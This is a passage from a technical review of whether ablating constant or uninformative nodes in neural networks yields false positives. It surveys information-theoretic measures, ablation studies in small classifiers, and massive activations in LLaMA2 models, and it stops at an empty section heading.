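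Uniform values can bring the false positive back. Suppose a researcher applies the single-connection procedure to h₁ and h₂, with values from −10 to 10 and the predicted class as the output. With h₂ at 0, the class is positive only when h₁ is above 5, which happens a quarter of the time, so h₁ scores 0.81 bits. With h₁ at 0, no value of h₂ in the range can bring z above 0, so h₂ scores 0 bits. The procedure therefore ranks h₁, the constant node, above h₂, which determines every prediction in normal use. Randomizing both nodes at once narrows the gap, but h₁ still scores higher, with about 0.45 bits compared with 0.09 for h₂.

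This doesn't refute effective information as a description of how a layer could respond. Marrow and colleagues used it to follow whole layers during training on flower measurements and small images of digits, and found that it changed most while the training error was falling fastest. They did not offer it as a way to find nodes that carry information about a dataset. Their test networks had no biases, which may make constant nodes more useful. A sigmoid node with incoming weights of zero outputs 0.5 for every input, so it could supply a missing bias.

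### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists distinguish between instructive causes, which determine the particular outcome, and permissive causes, which only allow a process to go ahead. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) gives the example of a protein whose presence triggers the formation of an entire body part. The protein is a simple switch that only permits a complex process. In the two-node network, h₂ is instructive. Node h₁ is an extreme case of a permissive cause, because the network works only when h₁ is near 5, and it always is.

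The philosopher James Woodward suggested in 2010 that causal specificity could clarify this distinction. A cause is specific to the extent that different states of it produce different effects. A radio's tuning dial is more specific than its on/off switch, for example, because each position of the dial selects a different station. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity* (2015), turned the idea into a formula:

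specificity = I(Ĉ; E)

E is the effect, and the hat on C means that the researcher sets the cause instead of observing it. This measure has the same form as Ay and Polani's flow, but the researcher has to choose how often to set each value of the cause. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without a distribution over those values.

*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) argues that separating permissive from instructive causes requires a second information measure alongside this one. However, a second measure wouldn't distinguish h₁ from h₂ if it used the same imposed values and depended only on how they match the predicted classes. When a researcher sets h₁ to 4 or 6 equally often, h₁ determines the predicted class exactly as h₂ does with −1 and +1, so both nodes would get the same score.

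This leaves a disagreement about what a large ablation effect means for a node like h₁. On one view, the large effect is an error of the method, because the researcher wanted to find nodes that process the input and h₁ doesn't process anything. The size of the effect also depends on an arbitrary choice about where to put a constant. The networks z = h₂, z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10 and z = 200h₁ + h₂ − 1,000 produce identical scores for every input, but zeroing h₁ shifts the score by 0 in the first, 10 in the second and 1,000 in the third, so the shift can't measure a property of the function that all three compute.

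On the other view, ablation has correctly found a bias stored in a hidden node. On Woodward's account of causation, something is a cause if intervening on it would change the effect, and h₁ meets this condition. Setting an ordinary bias of −10 to 0 would also ruin the classifier, and nobody would call that result spurious. A node that is constant on one dataset may also vary on another, and Marrow and colleagues wanted their measure to cover such possibilities.

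The two sides can agree on what the network does at each value of h₁ and still disagree about which values should count. The second view is right that the output depends on h₁, but this supports only the claim that the network needs h₁ to stay near 5. Until the researcher says which values are realistic, the influence of h₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, as the table above shows.

### Following one message

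Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, pick a quantity of interest, called the message M, and look for the connections that carry information about it. In an artificial network, the message could be the class label. Their method doesn't intervene on the system, so they don't have to choose which values to impose.

Measuring the mutual information between M and each connection separately is not enough. As in Bohm and colleagues' memory network, one connection can carry M ⊕ Z and another Z, where Z is a random bit and ⊕ means exclusive-or. Neither reveals M alone, so the message would seem to vanish and then reappear when a later node combines them. Taking one other connection into account fails if two random bits hide the message. Taking all the others into account fails if a connection has an exact duplicate, because the duplicate already provides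 everything the connection could add. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore allow any subset. A connection E carries information about M if

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

for at least one set S of other connections at the same time step. X(E) is the signal on E, and the vertical bar means that the signals on S are already known. They prove that whenever an output depends on the message, an unbroken path of such connections leads to it from the input.

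Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapt this definition to nodes in artificial networks and turn it into a score:

F(V) = the largest value of I(M; X(V) | X(S)) over all sets S of nodes in the same layer

Multiplying a node's score by the absolute value of an outgoing weight gives the score for that connection. A constant node always scores 0, because learning its value never reduces uncertainty about anything, whatever else one already knows. Hintze and Adami's relay information, covered in the next section, also accounts for the state of other nodes.

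The definition relies only on observation, so it can't establish that a node has an effect. Under this definition, Z in the example above carries information about M, even though Z is pure noise from elsewhere in the network. Any observational measure that assigns information about M to M ⊕ Z must also assign it to Z, since the two are statistically interchangeable. The 2021 paper adds that a node with a high score can have no effect if all its outgoing weights are zero, as with the right-pixel node in the first section.

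The same paper's second counterexample is a gate that carries no information about the message. Suppose the next node outputs ReLU(M + W), where the message M is 0 or 1 and the gating node W is always −2. The output is then always 0. If a researcher ablates W by setting it to 0, the output equals M, so removing a node that carried 0 bits raises the output's information about the message from 0 bits to 1.

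To test how well the score predicts real effects, Venkatesh and colleagues trained small classifiers on biased data and estimated how much information the activations carried about the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. They did this by training separate classifiers to predict each property from the activations. For a balanced yes-or-no property, an accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits of information. In 100 networks with three hidden nodes each, removing connections with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy or bias more, although straight-line fits left much of the variation unexplained. Gradually weakening the connections or nodes with the most information about the protected attribute, relative to the label, reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2 points.

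The researchers conclude that information flow can suggest where to intervene. But the connection scores include the size of the weight, so they might predict some of the damage even if the information term added nothing. Removing a connection also sends 0 to the next node, so the damage includes an offset effect that the scores don't measure. In a larger digit classifier with five hidden layers of six nodes, the fit was very poor and the correlations were low. The researchers suggest that single connections rarely matter much in a network of that size.

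### Redundancy and synergy

Venkatesh and colleagues' definition counts information that only appears when several signals are combined. Partial information decomposition separates this kind of information from the rest. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, give the equations for two nodes, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

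I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either node provides on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each node, and S is synergistic information, which only the two nodes together provide. The three familiar cases below use the predicted class as the target.

| Nodes | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ (constant) and h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
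| Two copies of the class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A constant node and an exclusive-or node both have zero mutual information with the class, but only the exclusive-or node has synergy with other nodes. A researcher who finds that a node has a large ablation effect but carries no information on its own can therefore check for synergy before calling the node a false positive.

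The wire-cutting measure can miss a redundant node, just as ablation can. Suppose three nodes are always identical and the output follows the majority. Cutting one connection changes nothing because the other two still form a majority, so its strength is 0 bits. Cutting two gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues warn that a set of connections can have an influence even when each has zero strength on its own. A set of constant nodes would still score 0, since all the random draws would equal the usual values.

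The decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so it needs an extra rule, and researchers have not agreed on one. The entries in the table are the same under any rule that keeps all four quantities nonnegative. But if two nodes carry independent bits and the target is the pair of bits, the result can depend on the rule. One would expect each node to have 1 bit of unique information, but one of the rules that Proca and colleagues use sets the redundancy R to the smaller of the two mutual informations, which gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The second rule they used to check their results gives the same answer in this case.

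Proca and colleagues also tested whether synergy predicts ablation damage. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten nodes either to copy one of two input bits or to compute the exclusive-or of both. They scored each node by its average synergy with the other nodes in its layer, then set nodes to 0 one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic nodes first did more damage, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Training with dropout increased redundancy and made the copying networks much more robust, so that they kept their performance until more than half of the nodes had been removed. The exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic nodes.

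Zero ablation includes offset effects, so the extra damage may not all come from lost synergy. But constant nodes have no synergy, so they would be among the first removed when nodes are ablated from least to most synergistic. Ablating nodes in that order did comparatively little damage, which suggests that constant nodes with large ablation effects were uncommon in these small networks.

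## Small networks in which information was measured and nodes were removed

The examples so far have mostly been networks built by hand, where it is easy to give a node no information and a large ablation effect. To find out whether training also produces such nodes, researchers have to measure information and ablation damage on the same nodes. Several groups have done roughly this, mostly in small image classifiers.

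### Relay information

Hintze and Adami treat a network as a channel from input to output and look for the hidden nodes that the information passes through. They divide the hidden layer into a set Y_R of candidate relay nodes and a set Y₀ of all the others. The relay information of Y_R is the information that input, output and Y_R share, given the state of Y₀:

I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

In their experiments, X_in is the correct digit for an image and X_out is the digit that the network reports. The three-way quantity is easier to follow as a difference:

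I_R = I(X_in; X_out | Y₀) − I(X_in; X_out | Y_R, Y₀)

The first term is the information that the correct digit and the reported digit share given the state of Y₀. The second is the information they share given the state of the whole hidden layer. The network has only one hidden layer, and that layer's state determines the reported digit, so the second term is 0.

If every node in Y_R is constant, knowing Y_R adds no information, so the two terms are equal and the relay information is 0 bits. In the network z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10, the constant node h₁ has 0 bits of relay information and h₂ has 1 bit. A node with a large ablation effect but no relay information is therefore a candidate false positive.

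A layer of 20 nodes has 1,048,575 nonempty subsets, and Hintze and Adami needed about 24 hours on a desktop computer to test them all. They also propose a greedy search, which took about 30 seconds. It starts with every node in Y_R, tries moving each one to Y₀, and keeps the move that leaves the most relay information. It then repeats this with the remaining nodes, for a total of 210 calculations with 20 nodes. Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets (at most about 9,400) carried more information than the ones the search picked.

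A short proof supports the search. Unless nodes hold redundant information, removing two together loses at least as much information as removing the single node whose removal loses the least, so the search only needs to consider one removal at a time. But suppose three nodes together hold the answer and two other nodes hold it as well. Removing any one of the five then loses no information about the answer, so the search may keep either group.

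The formula has an odd consequence that the paper does not discuss. Hintze and Adami call a node essential if moving it to Y₀ causes a large drop in relay information, and they write that a redundant node has no essentiality. But the formula conditions on Y₀, so an exact copy of a relay node takes all the relay information with it when it moves there. The proof uses a simpler quantity, the information that the remaining nodes carry about the output, without this conditioning. In a network that always gives the right answer to a balanced yes-or-no question, the two versions give the following losses:

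| Node moved to Y₀ | Loss under the relay formula | Loss under the version in the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant node | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One of two exact copies of the answer | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One node of an exclusive-or pair | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The paper's description of essentiality fits the right-hand column. The disagreement matters for telling redundancy from synergy, but a constant node gets 0 bits in both versions.

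### The digit classifier and its control

Hintze and Adami trained a network with 784 inputs, 20 hidden tanh nodes and 10 outputs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it reached 96% accuracy. As a control, they trained ten separate networks with two hidden nodes each to recognize one digit per network, until each reached 98% accuracy. They then combined the ten networks into a second network with 20 hidden nodes, set all the weights between the original networks to zero, and did no further training. In this composite network, a researcher knows in advance which two nodes should relay information about each digit.

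The search found the expected pairs, apart from some sampling noise. One other node appeared to relay information about the digit 1, but removing it did not hurt performance because the information was redundant. The ordinary network was not organized this way, and its nodes relayed information about many digits at once. Hintze and Adami found that a node in this network could be a relay without being essential, which they also attributed to redundancy.

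Hintze and Adami then compared relay information with the damage from knocking out the same nodes. For each digit, they fitted a linear regression to predict the damage to recognition of that digit from relay information. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. They attribute the weaker fit to information being spread more widely in the ordinary network.

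These percentages describe sets of nodes, not single nodes. A set containing one constant node and five informative ones will have high relay information, and removing it will cause a lot of damage, so a false positive in the set would go unnoticed. The regression also included the number of nodes in the set, because larger sets tend to carry more information and cause more damage when removed, so some of the explained variance may be due to size. The sets also overlap heavily because they all come from the same 20 nodes, so the very large test statistic that the paper reports (F > 150,000) overstates the amount of independent evidence.

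The unexplained variance, up to 55% in the ordinary network, could come from redundancy, from damage that doesn't increase linearly with information, or from offset effects, so it isn't a count of false positives either. The fit probably also depends on the training method. In *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) applied relay information to classifiers of the same size, training 100 for each dropout rate, and found that dropout significantly increased "functional smearing," in which one node takes part in recognizing several digits.

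The 60,000 images appear to be enough to estimate the layer's entropy, even though the layer has 2²⁰ possible states. Hintze and Adami found the entropy of the sorted activations to be 3.319 bits, equivalent to only about ten equally likely states. For ten such states, the standard formula for small-sample bias gives an error of around 0.0001 bits. If all 2²⁰ states were equally likely, the formula would give an error of about 12.6 bits, far more than the entropy being measured.

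### What the zero knockout leaves unsolved

Hintze and Adami chose to force nodes to 0 rather than to 1 or −1. They also considered replacing an activation with a random number, but this requires choosing a distribution and a range, and the random values still reach the output, so the node isn't really disabled.

Setting a hidden node to zero changes its value if it is stuck at either extreme, and this change can cause errors. Suppose a node is always 1 and has a weight of +0.5 to the output for "3" and −0.5 to the output for "8". Knocking it out lowers the score for "3" by 0.5 and raises the score for "8" by 0.5. Every image of a 3 on which "3" led "8" by less than 1 is now misclassified, even though the node carried no information. Replacing the node's value with its mean would change nothing, but Hintze and Adami report only the zero knockout.

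Low relay information together with a large knockout effect isn't enough to identify a false positive. Take two nodes a and b that are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and let the output score be

z = a + b − 1.4

The network classifies every input correctly, with scores of 0.6 and −1.4. Setting a to 0 changes the scores to −0.4 and −1.4, so every input is classified as negative and accuracy falls to 50%. Node a carries one full bit about the input, but it is redundant: its relay information given b is 0 bits, because b already determines the answer. Setting a to its mean of 0.5 gives scores of 0.1 and −0.9, and the network again classifies every input correctly. The damage from zeroing a is therefore an offset effect, and only a's own entropy distinguishes it from a constant node.

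### Where the false-positive claim comes from

Hintze and Adami did not experimentally test their statement, quoted earlier, that nodes without information can still disturb the output. They cite a 2022 paper by Bohm and colleagues and a master's thesis from Dalarna University, Sella's *Tracing Computations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The Bohm paper is probably *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, judging by its position in their reference list, which follows the order of citation and contains two Bohm papers from that year.

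Bohm and colleagues mutated the digital genomes from which they had evolved their networks, rather than knocking out nodes or adding noise to them. For each network that played the block-catching game perfectly, they produced 100 mutants and calculated the mutants' average score. Networks with more complicated information flow, measured by the number of arrows in a diagram of which nodes predict which, lost more of their performance. This held both for networks of logic gates and for small recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activations back in as inputs.

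A mutation can rewire a gate or change many weights at once, so the damage can't be attributed to particular nodes. The paper's exclusive-or pair shows a different mismatch from the one in Hintze and Adami's sentence, because the nodes in the pair look uninformative but do carry information.

The same networks probably did contain candidates for hidden nodes that carry little information but strongly affect the output. Each network had eight memory nodes. The diagrams leave out those with zero entropy, and the diagram for the simplest block-catching network shows only two. A logic gate can read a memory node that is always 0, and switching that node to 1 could change the gate's output. Bohm and colleagues were tracing information and had no reason to try this, so of the two cited works, only Sella's thesis could contain a direct test.

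### Recurrent networks

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) extended the method to networks with memory. The researchers used plain recurrent networks and two designs, GRUs and LSTMs, that have built-in controls on what to store and what to forget. Each network had 12 recurrent nodes and three outputs. In one task, the network had to remember three bits that arrived at different times. In the other, its input showed a moving block, and it later had to report the block's size, direction and brightness. A delay of one to five steps separated the last piece of information from the answer. They trained 20 networks for each condition and kept only those that reached 98% accuracy.

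The researchers measured relay information once all the information had arrived, and set nodes to 0 at that same moment. For each of the three things the network had to remember, they first zeroed all 12 nodes, then zeroed smaller and smaller sets, sparing the least informative nodes first. Zeroing the nodes that relayed a particular bit or property damaged the network's output for that one more than its output for the other two. This pattern appeared in both tasks and all three designs. The paper doesn't give the share of the variance in damage that was explained by relay information, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier 45% and 75%.

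This experiment could hardly have revealed a false positive. If a node had no information about any of the three properties, the researchers zeroed it only along with all the more informative nodes. The network had already lost its memory by then, so any extra damage from zeroing the uninformative node would have been invisible. To find a false positive, they would have had to zero the least informative node by itself.

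Zero may also be a poor replacement value in an LSTM, whose stored values, unlike tanh activations, have no fixed limits. Hintze and colleagues give this as a reason for not comparing the designs by adding noise. It is also a problem for the zero knockout, because setting a stored value to zero removes a much larger offset if the value averages 20 than if it averages 0.2.

The paper also reports that in GRUs and LSTMs, information mostly stayed in the same nodes after about three steps. In plain recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it moved from node to node at each step. Information stayed in place more when those networks were trained with varied delays. If a researcher measured a node before its information arrived and removed the node at a later step, an informative node could look like a false positive.

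### The dispute over selectivity

An older dispute concerns whether the nodes that respond most distinctively to one class are the ones that matter most. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues measured this with the selectivity index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is a node's average activation for its favorite class and μ_other is its average over all the other classes. A node that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. A node that responds to only one class scores 1, and a constant node scores 0.

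Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with the rise in test loss after zero ablation in three networks. The first was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 nodes. The second had 11 layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The third had 50 layers and was trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The last two were convolutional, meaning they apply the same filter at every position in an image. In these, the researchers ablated whole feature maps, each of which is the output of one filter at all positions.

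The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in the digit classifier. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so more selective feature maps there tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

The selectivity index can't show that the damaging but unselective nodes are false positives. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a node scores low if it carries a little information about every class. They also averaged each feature map's activity over all positions before calculating its index. A map that is active on the left for one class and on the right for another can therefore score 0 and still separate the two classes perfectly.

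Batch normalization rescales activations during training using their mean and variance over a group of examples. In the CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information with the class. A researcher using selectivity as a stand-in for information would have wrongly concluded that batch normalization reduced the information in the feature maps.

### Simpson's paradox across layers

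Amjad and colleagues tried to explain why informative nodes could seem unimportant. They trained fully connected networks, in which every node receives input from every node in the previous layer. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, had two hidden layers of 100 nodes each. The CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 nodes. The researchers used ReLU or sigmoid activations and several training methods, and averaged their results over 50 networks per setting, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

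They ablated nodes cumulatively instead of one at a time, because large networks are so redundant that losing one node often makes no visible difference. They ranked the nodes by an information measure, set them to 0 in order, starting from either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked, and recorded the classification error as more nodes were removed. If information indicates importance, removing the least informative nodes first should do less damage than removing nodes at random.

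When they ranked all the nodes of an MNIST network together, however, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing nodes at random. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in those trained with dropout. When they ranked each layer of the ReLU networks separately, removing nodes with little information about the class generally did little damage, and removing the most informative ones did a lot.

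This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Six made-up nodes show how it works:

| Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Accuracy lost after ablation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.1 | 10 |
| First | 0.2 | 12 |
| First | 0.3 | 14 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | 0.7 | 3 |
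| Second | 0.8 | 5 |

Within each layer, removing a more informative node does more damage, so the rank correlation between information and damage is 1. Across all six nodes, the correlation is −0.54.

The layers differ in this way because they compute different things. Nodes in the first layer detect general features, such as strokes, each of which carries little information about the class. Nodes in the second layer combine these features, so each node carries more information about the class, but several carry the same information and one can make up for the loss of another. Ranking all the nodes together by information puts most of the first layer at the bottom. Ablating from the bottom removes almost all of the first layer, which leaves the second layer with almost no features to combine.

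The later layer can't hold more total information about the class than the earlier one, since all its input comes through that layer. So if its individual nodes carry more, their information must overlap more. This supports Amjad and colleagues' explanation that redundancy makes the informative nodes of deeper layers easier to remove.

Amjad and colleagues say that this resolves the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. It probably does for the fully connected digit classifiers. It is less convincing for the convolutional networks, because Morcos and colleagues had already calculated the correlations layer by layer and still found a negative correlation in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. Combining layers can't explain a negative correlation within one layer. Morcos and colleagues also ablated one unit at a time to calculate the selectivity correlations, whereas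 Amjad and colleagues ablated many to produce their rankings. Redundancy between units could hide the importance of a selective unit when it is ablated alone, but neither paper tests whether this accounts for the remaining difference.

Even within layers, the relationship between a node's information and the effect of ablating it was uneven. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, ablating nodes by rank was hardly different from ablating them at random. These nodes had high entropy but little information about the class, and Amjad and colleagues suggest that they were informative only in combination. Ranking also made little difference in the second layer of the MNIST networks, but the nodes there were individually informative, so the likely cause was redundancy. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers had to ablate about 250 nodes to stop the network from classifying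 at all, although about 100 of those nodes were enough for full performance.

Overall accuracy can also hide an effect. Amjad and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues (2018) on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Removing single units barely changed overall accuracy, but removing the ten units in one layer that were most informative about a particular class reduced detection of that class by more than 40% on average. An informative unit can therefore look unimportant simply because the researcher averaged its effect over hundreds of classes that don't depend on it.

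### Why ReLU networks may have few false positives under zero ablation

Ablating the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks was the closest thing to a direct search for false positives. The layer had 250 nodes, of which only about 70 had any measurable information about the class. Setting those 70 to 0 completely disabled the classifier, while setting the other 180 or so to 0 all at once had a negligible effect. If many of the 180 had been constant nodes that later layers depended on, removing them should have seriously impaired the classifier.

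Amjad and colleagues describe the 180 nodes as inactive, which explains the result. A ReLU node that has stopped responding to the input usually outputs 0, so zero ablation doesn't change its output. This is true of the dead node in the two-pixel classifier. A ReLU node can be a strict false positive only if it is stuck at a positive value, which requires either constant inputs or a positive bias with negligible incoming weights.

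Nodes with other activation functions don't have this protection. A sigmoid node that has stopped responding could be stuck anywhere between 0 and 1, and a tanh node is typically stuck near −1 or 1 if its incoming sums are large. Zero ablation changes all of these outputs. Sigmoid networks should therefore have more false positives than ReLU networks, and a weaker relationship between information and damage. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their sigmoid networks, but they found the same in networks trained with batch normalization, so the offset effect is only one possible explanation. Comparing zero and mean ablation on the low-entropy nodes of the sigmoid networks would test it.

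Both sides of the selectivity dispute used zero ablation for their main results. Replacing activations with a value other than zero could change the ranking of nodes by damage, so both the negative and the positive correlation may reflect the choice of replacement value as well as the information in the nodes.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided having to choose a replacement value by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity, then comparing the trained networks. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing test accuracy, while training networks to be more selective made them worse. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need highly selective nodes. But a network trained to have unselective nodes can still carry all its information about the class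 in combinations of them, so the result doesn't show that a network can rely on uninformative nodes.

### Removing several nodes at once

If redundancy hides a node's importance, one remedy is to remove the node in combination with others. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) exhaustively lesioned the nodes and connections of a small network that played a classic arcade game, both one at a time and in combination. The single lesions gave biased estimates of what each element contributed and missed important details that the combined lesions revealed.

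They summarized the combined lesions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the nodes in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of node i in a network of n nodes is

φ(i) = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other nodes, and k is the number of nodes in S. This is equivalent to ablating every node, restoring them one at a time, and recording how much performance improves when node i returns. The Shapley value is the average improvement over all possible orders of restoration. All the nodes' values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every node ablated.

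Two nodes have only two possible orders, so the values are easy to work out. The table uses zero ablation and balanced yes-or-no tasks. In the network with two copies, a and b are both +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and z = a + b. A score of exactly 0 counts as a guess.

| Node | Accuracy lost when removed alone | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two copies | 0 points | 25 points |
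| Either node of an exclusive-or pair | 50 points | 25 points |
| h₁ (constant) in z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10 | 50 points | 25 points |
| h₂ (informative) in the same network | 50 points | 25 points |

The Shapley value corrects the error for the copies, which seemed useless when removed one at a time. It also avoids crediting each exclusive-or node with the whole 50 points. But it gives the constant node h₁ exactly as much credit as the informative node h₂. Restoring either node helps only if the other is already back, so the pattern of lesions doesn't distinguish them.

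Replacing the nodes with their means distinguishes h₁ from h₂. The network then classifies correctly whenever h₂ is intact, whether or not h₁ is, so h₂ has a Shapley value of 50 points and h₁ has 0. Lesioning every combination of nodes therefore accounts for redundancy and interaction between them, but if the lesions are zero ablations, every measurement still includes the offset effect.

### How many mismatches were false positives

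The experiments on information and selectivity above contain eight distinct mismatches between what nodes carry and what removing them does. This count includes Bohm and colleagues' exclusive-or pair, which nobody removed. None of the eight has been shown to be a false positive, meaning a node with little or no information about the input but a large ablation effect.

| Mismatch | Most likely cause |
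| --- | --- |
| Inessential relays in Hintze and Adami's ordinary network | Redundancy |
| The extra relay for the digit 1 in their composite network | Redundancy |
| Second layer of Amjad and colleagues' MNIST networks | Redundancy |
| Fourth layer of their CIFAR-10 networks | Redundancy |
| First layer of their CIFAR-10 networks | Synergy |
| Bohm and colleagues' exclusive-or pair | Synergy |
| Reversed ranking in Amjad and colleagues' whole networks | Comparison across layers |
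| Weak or negative correlations in Morcos and colleagues' networks | Partly comparison across layers, partly unexplained |

Most of these causes are the researchers' interpretations, and only the exclusive-or pair and the comparison across layers were demonstrated directly. The four cases of redundancy all involve informative nodes that are harmless to remove, the opposite of a false positive.

The absence of reported false positives in these experiments is weak evidence that they are rare, because hardly any of the experiments tested for them. Most ranked nodes by their information about the class, which does not distinguish constant nodes from nodes that vary in ways irrelevant to the class or informative only in combination with other nodes. The 180 inactive nodes are better evidence, but only for one layer of one kind of ReLU network under zero ablation.

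## Constant activations in large language models

The small networks had no confirmed false positives. But large language models contain nodes that carry no information about the prompt, and a researcher can identify many of them from the architecture alone. In some models, zeroing a few of these nodes destroys the model's ability to predict text.

### Why the first position never changes

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector, the running state, for each one. The running state starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for the token, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block first adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block, which contains the layer's hidden nodes, processes each position separately. Together, the running states make up the residual stream.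 Researchers can ablate a single number in a running state just like a hidden node's activation, so the definition of a false positive applies to it too. They identify such a number by its position in the text and its dimension, which is its place in the vector.

An attention block consists of several heads. For every position, a head computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. The score s_ki is high when the query at position k matches the key at position i. The head's output at position k is a weighted average of the values:

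output at k = Σ p_ki v_i, where p_ki = exp(s_ki) / Σ exp(s_kj)

Both sums run only over positions up to k because the causal mask hides all later tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. Its weight is exp(s) / exp(s) = 1 for any score s, so the head's output at that position is the token's own value.

Many models put the same start token, with the same embedding, in front of every prompt. If the state that enters a layer at this position is the same for every prompt, the attention and feed-forward blocks add the same vectors each time, so the state that leaves the layer is also the same. The argument repeats for the next layer. Every activation at the start token is therefore constant, including the hidden nodes, keys and values, and carries 0 bits about the rest of the prompt. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, has 131,072 such constants in its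 running states alone.

All later positions can still attend to the start token, so changing one of its constant activations can change the model's output. A researcher can't tell from this argument which constants matter.

Without a fixed start token, the first position holds an ordinary word. The causal mask still prevents that position from attending to later text, so its activations can depend only on the first word. This does not hold for models without a causal mask, such as Google's BERT, in which the first token can attend to the whole sentence.

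### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the running states are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. One layer holds about 40,000 activations for a short text, and at most four are massive. These always occupy the same two dimensions, at the first word and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first word. Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and stay about the same size until the last few layers.

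Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a start token, so the first word varied and the argument above does not guarantee that the activations were constant. Instead, they measured the activations' mean and standard deviation over 100 texts.

| Activation | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
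| Median-sized | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The massive activations vary by about 5.5% of their mean in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one, while the median-sized activations vary by more than their own mean.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations with fixed values in the layer where they first appear, and made no other changes to the computation. They measured perplexity on three text datasets. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. They also measured the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

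| Model and intervention | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, unmodified | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unmodified | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

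Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, since three of them offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing at most four numbers therefore leaves the model doing no better than guessing, while setting the same numbers to their means lowers the score by at most 0.02 percentage points. The means were computed on different text from the test data, so the result doesn't depend on matching the replacement values to that data.

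The variance-and-offset formula predicts this pattern for a nearly constant node. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, the offset makes up 99.7% of the mean squared shift that zeroing causes. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations and found no loss of performance. This rules out the possibility that changing any four activations harms the model, but the control changes them far less, moving each by about 0.2 instead of by hundreds or thousands.

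### How a constant controls attention

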